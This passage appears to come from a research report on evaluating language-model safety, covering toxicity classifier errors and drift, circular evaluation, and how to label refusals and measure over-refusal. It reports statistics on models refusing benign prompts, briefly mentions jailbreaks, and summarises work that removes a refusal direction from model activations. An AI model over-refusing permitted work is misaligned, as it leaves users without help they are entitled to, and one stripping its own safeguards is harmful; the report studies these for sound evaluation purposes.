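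In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, two of the researchers manually examined 928 false positives from the five services, along with estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. Slurs in text that the researchers did not consider hateful accounted for 23% of Perspective's false positives, neutral descriptions of a group for 16%, counterspeech for 9%, profanity for 6%, and dialect for 5%. These are shares of the errors in two datasets, so the 5% for dialect does not mean that Perspective handles dialect well. The two researchers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful, which would mean that the dataset labels were wrong.

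The coders classed none of Perspective's errors as reclaimed slurs, compared with 10% of the errors from OpenAI's service. That may reflect how they divided up the categories, because HateCheck, a 2021 test suite for hate speech detectors, had found that Perspective performed poorly on both reclaimed slurs and counterspeech.

In a Jigsaw study, showing classifiers more of the conversation did not improve their performance, even though it changed how people labeled comments. Context could make a comment seem more or less toxic to annotators, and a significant subset of labels changed when they could not see it. People evidently use context in ways that those classifiers could not learn from the available data.

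Swear words are common in insults, so classifiers can score a compliment that contains one as highly as abuse. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on 7,838 hand-labelled texts from six language models, excluding refusals. The models wrote about 34 identity groups, with and without jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Profanity appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts and 53% of GPT-4's. Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts as non-hateful, but only 46.3% of GPT-4's.

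Perspective wrongly flagged about 390 of GPT-4's 726 non-hateful texts, which is more than the 321 hateful texts GPT-4 produced. Few users see this much swearing from a chatbot. Becker and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with newer models, noticed that the jailbreak prompts led to swearing even when the content wasn't hateful.

### Abuse without suspicious words

One ToxiGen sentence claims that a person's worth correlates directly with the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur, insult or group name, and its tone is matter-of-fact. Researchers call this implicit hate, and it is the main reason for Perspective's high miss rate on ToxiGen.

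All five services in Hartmann and colleagues' audit had trouble with ToxiGen statements, half of which were hateful. Amazon's service missed 51.9% of the hateful statements and Microsoft's missed 63.9%. Google's general moderation service, which is separate from Perspective, missed only 35.5%, but it also flagged 39.1% of the harmless statements. It flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The audit lists a miss rate of 33.2% for OpenAI's service, but this doesn't fit the service's other results. Its accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%.

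Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen because they scored below the threshold, but its scores were still informative. Its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones. An evaluator could catch more hateful statements by lowering the threshold, but this would also produce more false positives on the kind of harmless text described above.

The word-level analysis found that pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful statements that the services missed. A sentence saying that a minority is lucky to be allowed into the country at all might score lower for this reason. The coders attributed 24% of Perspective's misses to implicit hate and 8% to positive terms. They judged another 11% not to be hateful and were unsure about 12%. Even without those last two groups, Perspective would have missed well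 over half of the hateful ToxiGen statements.

Classifiers miss coded language because the word is missing from the training comments or appears there with an innocent meaning. "Presstitutes", made from "press" and "prostitutes", is an insult for journalists in Indian social media. Ghosh and colleagues found that a sentence scored 0.18 with this word and 0.71 with "prostitutes in the press" in its place. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) cites work on German Telegram messages in which researchers substantially lowered Perspective's scores by putting well-known antisemitic codes into the messages. New codes keep appearing, so training on more old comments will not solve this permanently.

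Abuse can also be polite and contain no coded language. A writer can argue in measured language that some group should have fewer rights, and each sentence may look like ordinary political discussion. Becker and colleagues cite SoftHateBench, a recent benchmark of hostile texts that stay within platforms' rules. Many systems that detect explicit hate failed on the benchmark's reasoned versions of it. This is probably the most worrying gap for evaluators of chatbots, because chatbots usually write in a measured, reasoned style.

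### The same text in another language

Evaluators who compare toxicity rates across languages assume that a given score means the same thing in each. This was false for Perspective in German. Nogara and colleagues machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the translations.

Translation software is unlikely to have caused most of the gap by softening the insults, because Italian tweets kept nearly the same scores when translated into English. Nogara and colleagues report similar results after translating Italian tweets into both German and English.

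Both medians are far below any usual threshold, but the difference extends to high scores, so it affects the toxicity rate. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, roughly ten times as many exceeded 0.7 in German as in English translation. Nogara and colleagues also report that the gap grows with the German score (a correlation of 0.9), but they calculated the gap from the German score itself, so some correlation would appear even if the errors were random.

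Nogara and colleagues found the same bias in Wikipedia summaries, which have little reason to be abusive. They compared the German and English summaries of about 12,000 topics, and the German ones scored higher. The summaries in each pair were not translations of each other, so this comparison is looser than the one with tweets. German scores also clustered at a few exact values. In a separate collection of tweets from German-speaking countries, the ten most common scores made up more than 10% of the total, which suggests a fault in the model. Umlauts don't explain this clustering, since German tweets without them had the same peaks, and the cause remains unknown. The scores were collected in 2022 and 2023, and Jigsaw may have changed the model since.

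A smaller test in *From One to Many* (2024), a paper on reducing toxicity in multilingual models, supports the main finding. It scored 50 clearly hateful sentences in six languages, most of them machine translations. Average scores were higher in German and Portuguese, and the paper concludes that toxicity results are not directly comparable across languages. A chatbot that behaves identically in German and English could therefore get a much higher toxicity rate in German.

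Classifiers can also score toxic text too low. Ghosh and colleagues used Perspective to score two versions of a short English sentence that opens with an insult. The version with a strong English swear word scored 0.97, and the version with a Hindi equivalent in Latin letters scored 0.10. Perspective failed to recognise one Hindi insult in English text, a mix that Indian users often write. The rest of the sentence was in English, so the test doesn't measure Perspective's accuracy on text written entirely in Hindi, although later papers sometimes present it as a comparison between Hindi and English. Jigsaw has since reported that a newer model behind Perspective handles mixed languages better, so the score of 0.10 may be out of date.

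### From forum comments to chatbot answers

A slur in a forum comment is often an attack, but a chatbot's answer may contain one because the user asked what it means. A good answer would repeat the slur, name the group it targets, and explain why people find it degrading, all of which can raise the toxicity score. A fluent essay arguing that the same group is inferior may contain nothing that a classifier associates with abuse. A model that explains slurs well could easily have a higher toxicity rate than one that writes polite prejudice.

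Classifiers sometimes do better on text from language models than on text by people. In HateBench, Perspective had an F1 score of 0.821 on model outputs and 0.679 on posts by people. But its score varied widely between models, with 0.878 for GPT-3.5 and 0.621 for GPT-4. Besides the swearing, Shen and colleagues point to GPT-4's more varied vocabulary and less natural sentences to explain the lower GPT-4 score. An evaluator who used Perspective to compare these two models would partly be measuring how accurately it scores each model's style of writing.

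The groups a classifier misjudges most can differ between human-written posts and model outputs. On human-written posts, Perspective's F1 score was higher for texts about gay people (0.804) than for texts about straight people (0.757). On model outputs the order was reversed, with 0.667 for texts about gay people and 0.834 for texts about straight people. A bias test on forum comments is therefore a poor guide to which groups a classifier will misjudge in a chatbot's answers.

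Newer models make some of these errors harder to study. Becker and colleagues reran the HateBench prompts on nine models, with and without jailbreaks, and used GPT-5-mini to label the outputs. GPT-5-mini labeled no texts from GPT-5-nano, gpt-oss-20b or a later version of GPT-4 as hateful, but it labeled 1,253 from Mistral-7B-Instruct as hateful. If a model really produces nothing hateful, every text flagged as hateful is a false positive, and the reported rate depends entirely on the detector.

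GPT-5-nano declined 1,521 of the 1,836 requests. Both studies removed refusals before testing the detectors, so they didn't measure how often a detector flags a refusal such as "I can't write insults about gay people". An ordinary toxicity rate includes refusals, which may be most of the responses scored for a cautious model.

### How much newer scorers help

Newer classifiers are probably somewhat better than older ones, but the direct evidence is modest. Becker and colleagues found that OpenAI's current moderation model and the one it replaced both had an F1 score of 0.838 on the original HateBench texts. On GPT-4's texts the new model scored 0.658 and the old one 0.673, so the weakness that Shen and colleagues found remained. The new model came first on the texts that Becker and colleagues generated themselves, but the labels for those texts came from GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model,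 and they suspect that this favoured the new moderation model.

GPT-5-mini, also tested as a judge, agreed with the original human labels on 86.4% of the texts, about as often as TweetHate, a much smaller classifier developed for tweets. Most of its errors were false positives. It labeled 748 of 4,197 non-hateful texts as hateful, and 270 of 3,641 hateful texts as non-hateful. Overall, it labeled 52% of the collection as hateful, compared with 46% in the human labels. Its accuracy also varied by group, with an F1 score of 0.959 for texts about Christians and about 0.76 for texts about Black or Asian people.

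Toxicity classifiers are still weak in other languages. Becker and colleagues cite SEA-HateCheck, a recent benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, which showed persistent failures on slang and implicit hate. They also cite research in which general language models with multilingual prompts often did worse than specialised classifiers on real-world data.

Open guard models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard might do better on quotation and counterspeech, because the user's question can show why an answer contains a slur. But neither HateBench nor its replication included an open guard model, and the comparison by Artificial Analysis used only prompts. Jigsaw found that context did not help its classifiers, so it may not help guard models either, although Jigsaw's classifiers were much less capable than current language models.

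A direct test would need human-labelled chatbot answers, including ones that quote slurs to explain them, refusals that name a group, and politely worded prejudice. Evaluators would have to report the error rate for each kind separately, because a classifier that wrongly flags many explanations and misses a lot of polite prejudice can still produce a plausible overall toxicity rate.

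## What happens when the scoring tool changes or also shapes the model

A classifier's errors also change when its developers retrain it. Users of a hosted service such as Jigsaw's Perspective may not find out about the retraining. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all. A model's toxicity rate can therefore fall even though its outputs have stayed the same.

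### The same texts, scored twice

Pozzobon and colleagues measured this effect on RealToxicityPrompts, whose original Perspective scores date from before September 2020. When they rescored the same prompts in February 2023, the number counted as toxic (scoring above 0.5) fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

That is a drop of 46%. Pozzobon and colleagues report 49% in both their preprint and the December 2023 conference version, and Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review repeats that figure, but the counts don't support it.

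About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Scores for the full sentences shifted too. Gehman and colleagues had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, but by 2023 the top quarter held 5,228 and the bottom quarter 48,600.

Recent results were also out of date. UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.332 in its developers' paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later, the figure was 0.236, and they found no announcement that would explain the change. UDDIA's developers had also taken the results for other methods from a 2021 paper. This probably favoured UDDIA, because Perspective had become more lenient by the time they used it. With 2023 scores for all the outputs, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods than it had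 in the original comparison.

HELM had a similar problem because its maintainers scored each model's outputs only once, when they added the model. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in rank. A model's rank could change even when its own value didn't. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B stayed at 9.6% but dropped two places because others overtook it. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, rising from 35th place to 23rd as its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

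A change of 1.7 percentage points moved a model twelve places because the models' scores were very close together. If HELM's 1,000 prompts have the same mix as the full dataset, about 220 of them are toxic, which gives 1,100 continuations per model. A change of 1.7 points is then about 19 texts. The standard error of a 9% rate on 1,100 texts is nearly one point, even if every text is independent, so the order in the middle of the table was already unreliable before Perspective changed. The broad ranking was more stable, with Cohere's models among the ten least toxic both before and after the change.

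### Old prompt scores with new output scores

Many researchers take the prompt scores that came with RealToxicityPrompts and score only their own model's outputs. They use the prompt scores to sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic, so two versions of Perspective end up in one result. Pozzobon and colleagues calculated what this does to HELM's figures. Here are the toxic fractions for text-curie-001, with identical outputs in every row:

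| Prompt scores | Output scores | On toxic prompts | On non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| Old | New | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| New | New | 12.8% | 2.1% |

The mixed version in the middle row makes the model look best on both kinds of prompt because the old toxic group contains many prompts that the newer Perspective scores as non-toxic. If HELM's sample changed in the same proportion as the full dataset, the figures imply that about 5% of the continuations of those prompts were toxic. That is well below the 12.8% for prompts that both versions score as toxic, but above the 1.7% for the old non-toxic group. Moving those prompts from the toxic group to the non-toxic group therefore raises both averages, although the total number of toxic outputs stays the same.

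The 12.8% is consistent, but it covers a smaller and harsher set of prompts than the original 10.7% did, so it doesn't mean the model is worse than first reported. Mixing versions is most misleading when researchers compare a new model with older published results. The comparison is still fair if they score every model's outputs on the same day and sort the prompts in the same way.

### The end of Perspective

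Researchers will not be able to rescore anything with Perspective after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and its own mission has changed. It will not directly help users migrate.

Of the 241 papers in the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, 83 used Perspective as a baseline for detecting toxicity or hate speech, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 critiqued the tool. These counts are probably low, because the team could not obtain 57 of the papers it found by searching three bibliographic databases, and it found another 12 only by tracing the origins of datasets.

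Hartmann and colleagues have also published an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Each record has the time of the query and six scores, including toxicity, insult and threat. The archive omits the texts, so users have to get them from the original datasets, and some posts may disappear from the platforms that host them. Perspective doesn't provide a version number, so if Jigsaw updated it during those three months, the archive may contain scores from two versions.

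The 2020 version of Perspective is no longer available, and the archive of old scores can't provide scores for new text, such as the output of a model released in 2027. An evaluator can run another classifier on the archived texts and compare its scores with Perspective's, which is useful for choosing a threshold. Someone could also train an imitation of Perspective on the archived scores, but it would copy Perspective's mistakes and might behave differently on text unlike the archived datasets.

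Hartmann and colleagues want a replacement whose version people can hold constant and cite, and whose developers state what it measures and where it stops being valid. They think no available classifier meets both conditions. They say OpenAI's moderation endpoint meets neither, partly because its name, "omni-moderation-latest", can point to a different model at any time. Detoxify uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which they consider too vague.

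Their objection to guard models, that people don't track prompt versions carefully, seems easy to address. An evaluator can keep a copy of a downloadable guard model and publish the exact prompt, so that the scorer doesn't change. EleutherAI's evaluation software already does something like this for benchmarks. Each task has a version number, which contributors raise whenever they make a breaking change.

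Validity is harder to establish because it requires human labels on the kind of text the model produces. The best replacement is probably an open-weight classifier with a fixed prompt, plus a human-labelled sample of the outputs it scored. Hartmann and colleagues similarly recommend human labels where possible and calibrated open-weight classifiers otherwise.

### When the same classifier trains and grades

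A classifier that never changes can still give misleading results if developers also use it to build the model. Researchers call this circular evaluation, and it works like this:

1. A developer scores the training documents and deletes the ones that the classifier flags. Some of them are harmless, such as posts by gay people about their lives. Abuse that the classifier misses stays in.
2. The model learns from what is left. It becomes less likely to write anything that resembles the deleted text, harmless or not, but it can still learn polite prejudice.
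3. An evaluator scores the model's outputs with the same classifier. The classifier misses the polite prejudice again, and the toxicity rate doesn't reveal which harmless subjects the model has become worse at writing about.

The problem is easier to see when a developer filters the outputs directly. The invented classifier from the start of this report flagged 80 of 100 toxic responses and 45 of 900 harmless ones. If the developer blocks everything it flags, 875 responses remain, and 20 of them are toxic. The true toxicity rate has fallen from 10% to 2.3%, but scoring the remaining responses with the same classifier gives a rate of 0%.

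DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* compared automatic scores with human ratings of detoxified models. The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and other versions on text filtered with Perspective. The strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the documents. They chose Perspective as the filter because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation, so they knew they were optimizing for that evaluation.

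They also tried filtering outputs by drawing up to four samples and stopping at the first one with a very low toxicity score. They scored these samples with a separate classifier to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and evaluation. A third method, PPLM, uses a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text.

On toxic prompts, the toxicity probability measured by Perspective fell from 87% to 41% with the strictest training filter, and to 8% when the output filter was added. The researchers then had people rate 300 continuations per setting, with at least three raters for each. They oversampled high-scoring texts and reweighted the overall results to compensate. The raters also found the detoxified models less toxic, which confirmed the direction of the change in Perspective's scores.

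The scores were much less reliable for individual texts. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters considered far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest treatments most of these texts were false positives. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. After filtering that strict, a further fall in the score could simply mean the model was mentioning gay people less often.

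Circularity isn't needed to explain all of this. When a model produces less toxic text, a larger share of what any classifier flags will be wrong. The invented classifier's precision, for example, falls from 64% to 14% if only one in a hundred outputs is toxic instead of one in ten. The correlations with human ratings allow a more direct check:

| Treatment | Perspective and human raters | Separate classifier and human raters |
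|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Strictest training filter, using Perspective | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter, using the separate classifier | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The experiment gives good evidence that automatic scores become less trustworthy after detoxification, but only mixed evidence that this happens mainly because the same classifier both filters and scores. If that were the main cause, each classifier should do worst on the model it had helped to filter. Perspective fits this pattern, since its correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.30 after it filtered the training data, while the separate classifier's barely changed. But the separate classifier did slightly better on the outputs it had filtered itself, and Perspective did worse on them. With about 300 texts per setting, some of these differences could be noise.

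### What a lower toxicity rate can cost

The evidence is clearer that detoxification passes a classifier's mistakes on to the model. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2, all trained on labelled comments from Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset. They then measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to the model. Ideally, detoxification would raise perplexity on toxic text and leave it unchanged on other text.

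With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned a minority identity. With GeDi, another detoxification method, set to a high strength, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African-American English tweets as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English, up from about three times before detoxification. That is an extreme case, and perplexity can rise enormously when a model gives a few words almost no probability, so it doesn't mean the writing was 400 times worse.

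To check writing quality, Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2. The detoxified models were less toxic, but they wrote consistently worse after African-American English prompts than after the others. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often when the prompt was in African-American English. One GeDi continuation was "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". This is useless to the person who wrote the prompt, but it helps keep the toxicity rate low because it contains nothing toxic.

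*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also compared the two dialects, using a different set of tweets as prompts. After the strictest training filter, the toxicity probability according to Perspective was 22% for African-American English prompts and 14% for White-Aligned English. Human raters did not see that gap. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the ratings. But the model's predictions had deteriorated more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English. An evaluator who relied on Perspective would have reported extra toxicity that people didn't find and missed this deterioration.

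These experiments used small models that continue text, so their numbers don't apply to current chatbots. The same loop can still occur if a developer uses a guard model to select training examples and then reports safety results from the same guard model.

### Freezing a classifier also has a cost

Never updating a classifier would keep its scores consistent, but it would also preserve mistakes that retraining fixes. Pozzobon and colleagues list the prompts whose Perspective scores changed most between 2020 and 2023. "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, the start of a sentence about arthropods from 0.84 to 0.11, and one about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, from 0.87 to 0.01. The 2023 version also recognised some compound swear words that the earlier one had missed, and one prompt containing such a word rose from 0.11 to 0.89.

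The prompts whose scores changed most are naturally the clearest mistakes, so they don't prove that most of the 10,000 reclassified prompts were corrections. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19, and some prompts may have dropped below 0.5 because scores were generally lower. Deciding which changes were improvements would require human labels. Still, a classifier frozen in 2020 would keep flagging the football club and would not recognise coded insults invented since.

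Evaluators who have kept the outputs can continue the old series with the frozen classifier and score the same outputs with the new version. Any difference in the rate between versions on identical outputs comes from the change in classifier. Scoring two models with the same version rules out the update as the cause of any difference between them.

### Keeping rates comparable

For a downloadable classifier, an evaluator should record the exact file version, the threshold, and any prompt or policy. For a hosted service, the date of scoring is often the best substitute for a version number. Prompts and outputs need scores from the same version, and results from an earlier paper are comparable only if someone has rescored its outputs with that version. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to assume that scores are out of date if the outputs behind them are not public.

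Pozzobon and colleagues propose that benchmarks keep a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the maintainers rescore whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores change, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model, and where that is impossible they should mark the old results as outdated or remove them. The control set should include many texts near the threshold, because an update to the scoring tool can move those across it while obvious insults stay above. An ordinary classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so even a small change points to an update. A language-model judge can give different answers by chance, so the maintainers first need to know how much its results normally vary.

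Saving the outputs matters most, because rescoring is impossible without them. Pozzobon and colleagues could do their study only because other researchers had released or shared their outputs. Companies also retire models, and then nobody can generate the outputs again. Teams with a long series of Perspective results have until the end of December 2026 to score their saved outputs with both Perspective and its replacement. After that, they can still score old outputs with the replacement, but they can't get Perspective scores for new ones.

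## What counts as a rejection

Rejections can be hard to label, although they look easier to recognise than toxicity. Many responses fall between "I can't help with that" and a full set of instructions. Evaluators need to decide how to label these responses before choosing a keyword list or a judge. Otherwise their choice of tool will determine the labels, and they may not notice.

Counting partial compliance as rejection can change the rejection rate noticeably. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), one researcher labelled 100 responses by hand and found 58 refusals, 34 cases of compliance and 8 of partial compliance. The study counts partial compliance as declining, so the rejection rate for this sample is 66%, compared with 58% if only full refusals count. Hard-to-label responses were overrepresented in the sample, so the gap would probably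 be smaller in an ordinary one.

### Borderline responses under two sets of rules

Two papers include detailed rules for their judges. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared refusals in 23 languages and labelled each response as a refusal or not. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) studied how to read information from a model's internal state and used a judge to label more than 9,000 responses as "comply", "refuse" or "ambiguous".

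Suppose a user asks how to get through a neighbour's locked front door without being noticed. This table shows invented responses to that request and the labels that each paper's rules imply.

| Response | Aziz and colleagues | Lee and Kondor |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then answer: "Breaking in is a crime", followed by full instructions | Not a refusal | Comply |
| Apology, then compliance: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. In general, though, you would...", followed by full instructions | Not a refusal | Comply |
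| Partial answer: an explanation of how door locks work, but not of how to open one | Not a refusal | Refuse |
| Safe alternative: "You could ask your neighbour for a spare key." | Refusal | Probably refuse |
| Clarifying question: "Has your neighbour asked you to do this?" | Not a refusal | No clear rule |
| Garbled reply: "Door the door is key of open." | Not a refusal | No clear rule |
| Filter block or empty output | No clear rule | No clear rule |

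Neither paper counts a real answer as a refusal just because it opens with a warning or an apology, but they disagree about partial answers. Aziz and colleagues don't count a response as a refusal if it answers any part of the request. Lee and Kondor count an on-topic response as a refusal if it leaves out the details someone would need to cause harm. If 100 harmful prompts lead to 60 plain refusals, 20 partial answers of this kind and 20 full answers, the rejection rate is 60% under Aziz and colleagues' rule and 80% under Lee and Kondor's.

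Both rules are defensible. Lee and Kondor's rule measures how often the user failed to get usable harmful content, while Aziz and colleagues' rule is closer to measuring how often the model declined. A reader who sees only a rejection rate of 80% can't tell which of these it measures.

Models also ask clarifying questions in response to benign prompts, for example when a user writes "Please classify this text" and forgets to include the text. Lee and Kondor label a request for the missing text as ambiguous. They keep it in the denominator but count it as neither a refusal nor compliance, so their rejection rate is the same as under Aziz and colleagues' rule. *CompOrca* (2026), which labels a large collection of training examples, puts failures to answer an unanswerable request in the same class as refusals. That class also includes replies such as "I can't browse the internet", in which the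 model says it lacks an ability. According to the paper, anyone who wants only safety refusals will have to sort the class further.

Off-topic replies get opposite labels in different papers. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in how models handle requests that shift power, counts vague filler and off-topic text as refusals because neither advances the user's goal. It also used its rules to choose a judge model, and preferred one candidate partly because that candidate recognised when a response had replaced the user's goal with a different one.

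A filter block counts as a rejection, but an empty output is harder to label because it could come from a filter, a network error, or a model that reached its token limit while reasoning, before answering. Evaluators therefore need to record why an output is empty and rerun the prompt if the cause was technical.

Length limits can create a similar problem. Aziz and colleagues generated at most 128 tokens per response, roughly 100 words of English and probably fewer in languages such as Burmese. If a model began with a long warning, the limit may have cut off the answer that would have followed.

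A judge can misclassify responses even when the rule is clear. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 responses by hand and disagreed with their judge on 45. In 32 of those, the judge had labeled the response a refusal and the human annotators had not. The rejection rate in that sample was 24.3% based on the judge's labels and 21.2% based on the annotators' labels.

### Separate scores for refusal and harm

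Refusal and harm can be scored separately, so that one label doesn't have to cover both. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, scored both in an experiment on 13 open chat models. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that largely controlled whether it refused. Removing this direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

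"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" gives every response two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the response contains at least one phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a guard model, labels the response safe. The paper uses both because a list of phrases can't show whether a response is coherent or harmful. A model that had started to write nonsense would also stop using these phrases, and its refusal score would fall. In the paper's experiments both scores fell, which is evidence that the models were producing harmful content instead of nonsense.

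The two scores can disagree in either direction. For example, if a user asks for a forged reference and the model replies "I'm sorry you lost your job. Here is a letter from your last employer", the phrase list matches "I'm sorry" and the harmful response is counted as a refusal.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) includes an example of the opposite case, a harmless response with no standard refusal phrase. Kim and Kim split the refusals in a safety training set into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of what is wrong with the request, and trained some models only on the explanations. When asked how to blow up a house, one of these models replied that it was illegal and dangerous and suggested seeking professional help with any problems in the home.

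A phrase list would probably miss many refusals from a model trained without the stock refusal statement, making the model look unsafe. Kim and Kim used a language-model judge instead. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard test set, whether or not its training refusals contained the statement. On XSTest's safe prompts, leaving out the statement raised compliance from 39% to 71%. On a second set of harmful prompts, compliance rose from 2% to 6%, so the change may have made the model slightly less safe.

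### Partial compliance and safe completions

A graded scheme gives partial answers their own label. *FalseReject* uses three classes: direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. Safe partial compliance means that the response recognises a safety concern and avoids harmful content but still engages constructively with the request. From these classes, its researchers calculate a useful safety rate (USR) for each kind of prompt:

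$$\text{USR}_{\text{toxic}} = \frac{\text{direct refusals} + \text{safe partial compliance}}{\text{all toxic prompts}}$$

$$\text{USR}_{\text{benign}} = \frac{\text{full compliance} + \text{safe partial compliance}}{\text{all benign prompts}}$$

They also report an ordinary compliance rate, which leaves out partial compliance. Combining it with the USR shows roughly what a two-way label hides. These are results on the dataset's benign test prompts:

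| Model | Anything short of full compliance | Direct refusal | Safe partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.47% | 0.34% | 12.13% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.86% | 0.51% | 17.35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.57% | 13.40% | 8.17% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43.72% | 25.44% | 18.28% |

A simple rejection rate, shown in the first column of figures, would put Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B less than four points apart. But Llama-3.2-1B refused outright about 26 times as often. A user of Mistral-7B would nearly always have received some help.

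The USR also counts partial compliance as a success on both toxic and benign prompts, so a model that gave a cautious half-answer to everything would score 100% on both. *FalseReject*'s training data encourages similar answers. Its example responses distinguish safe from unsafe readings of a request, answer the safe one and warn about the unsafe one. Training on these examples as well as general data raised the benign USR of Llama-3-8B from 57.37% to 98.82%, but the USR alone can't show how many of the new responses were full answers. Publishing the shares of all three classes would solve this.

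Partial answers became more important in 2025, when OpenAI began training its models to give what it calls safe completions. Earlier training had taught models to refuse or comply depending on how harmful the request looked. The newer training focuses on the safety of the response instead, and teaches models to be as helpful as they can within the safety rules. If a user asks about the neighbour's door, the model might explain how locks work and recommend a locksmith.

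With this kind of training, a falling rejection rate is compatible with equal or better safety. Here is an invented example with 100 harmful prompts:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 90 | 40 |
| Harmless partial answers | 0 | 52 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 8 |

The new model gives fewer harmful answers than the old one, but the rejection rate falls from 90% to 40% if partial answers don't count as rejections. Lee and Kondor count a partial answer as a rejection if it omits the dangerous details, and under their rule the rate rises from 90% to 92%.

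Safe completions also make the share of harmful answers harder to measure. A short refusal is almost always harmless, but scoring a partial answer requires judging whether its details would help someone do damage. Scoring errors therefore matter more as partial answers become more common.

### Benign prompts that look harmful

Researchers measure over-refusal with benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the rate depends heavily on how they choose the prompts. XSTest uses handwritten prompts, while OR-Bench and FalseReject use language models to write prompts on a larger scale.

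*FalseReject* goes further in selecting difficult prompts. One model writes a harmless prompt that looks dangerous, and another tries to determine whether it is dangerous. The first model uses this feedback to revise the prompt. A prompt is kept only if at least one of four other models refuses it and a final check finds it benign. Human annotators then select the test set of about 1,100 prompts.

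*FalseReject*'s researchers tested eight models on several such datasets. These are the rejection rates for four of the models, with the average for all eight:

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | *FalseReject* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.20% | 8.50% | 58.13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.60% | 23.10% | 84.33% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 15.20% | 5.30% | 42.46% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.20% | 0.70% | 18.28% |
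| Average of eight models | 12.10% | 6.20% | 40.65% |

The average on *FalseReject* is more than six times the average on OR-Bench. That is partly by design, since *FalseReject* discarded every prompt that all four of its filtering models answered. The order of the models can change too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than Llama-3.1-405B on XSTest and clearly worse on *FalseReject*. (The XSTest difference comes to five prompts out of 250.)

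People can also disagree about whether a prompt is benign. Growing cannabis at home is legal in Canada and a crime in many other countries, so whether a request for advice is harmless depends on where the user lives. *FalseReject*'s annotators kept prompts that a model could answer safely "when sufficient context is provided", but the prompts don't necessarily provide it. A careful model might answer only the safe reading, and a two-way label could count that against the model even though it may be the best response.

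Some prompts in a benign set may be harmful by any standard. In the worked example from Cui and colleagues' OR-Bench paper, 1.8% of the finished dataset was toxic. If the same were true of the real dataset, a model that rejected only the toxic prompts would appear to over-refuse 1.8% of the time. Mistral-7B, with a rate of 0.7%, would then have answered some prompts it should have rejected. Small differences between rates near zero are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

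Lee and Kondor set aside 100 prompts with disputed or unclear status, judged them under the same rules as the others, and reported them separately where relevant. This seems better than forcing them into the benign or harmful group. Evaluators could also have several people label each prompt, then report one over-refusal rate for the prompts that everyone considered benign and another for the rest.

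### Models that do not understand the prompt

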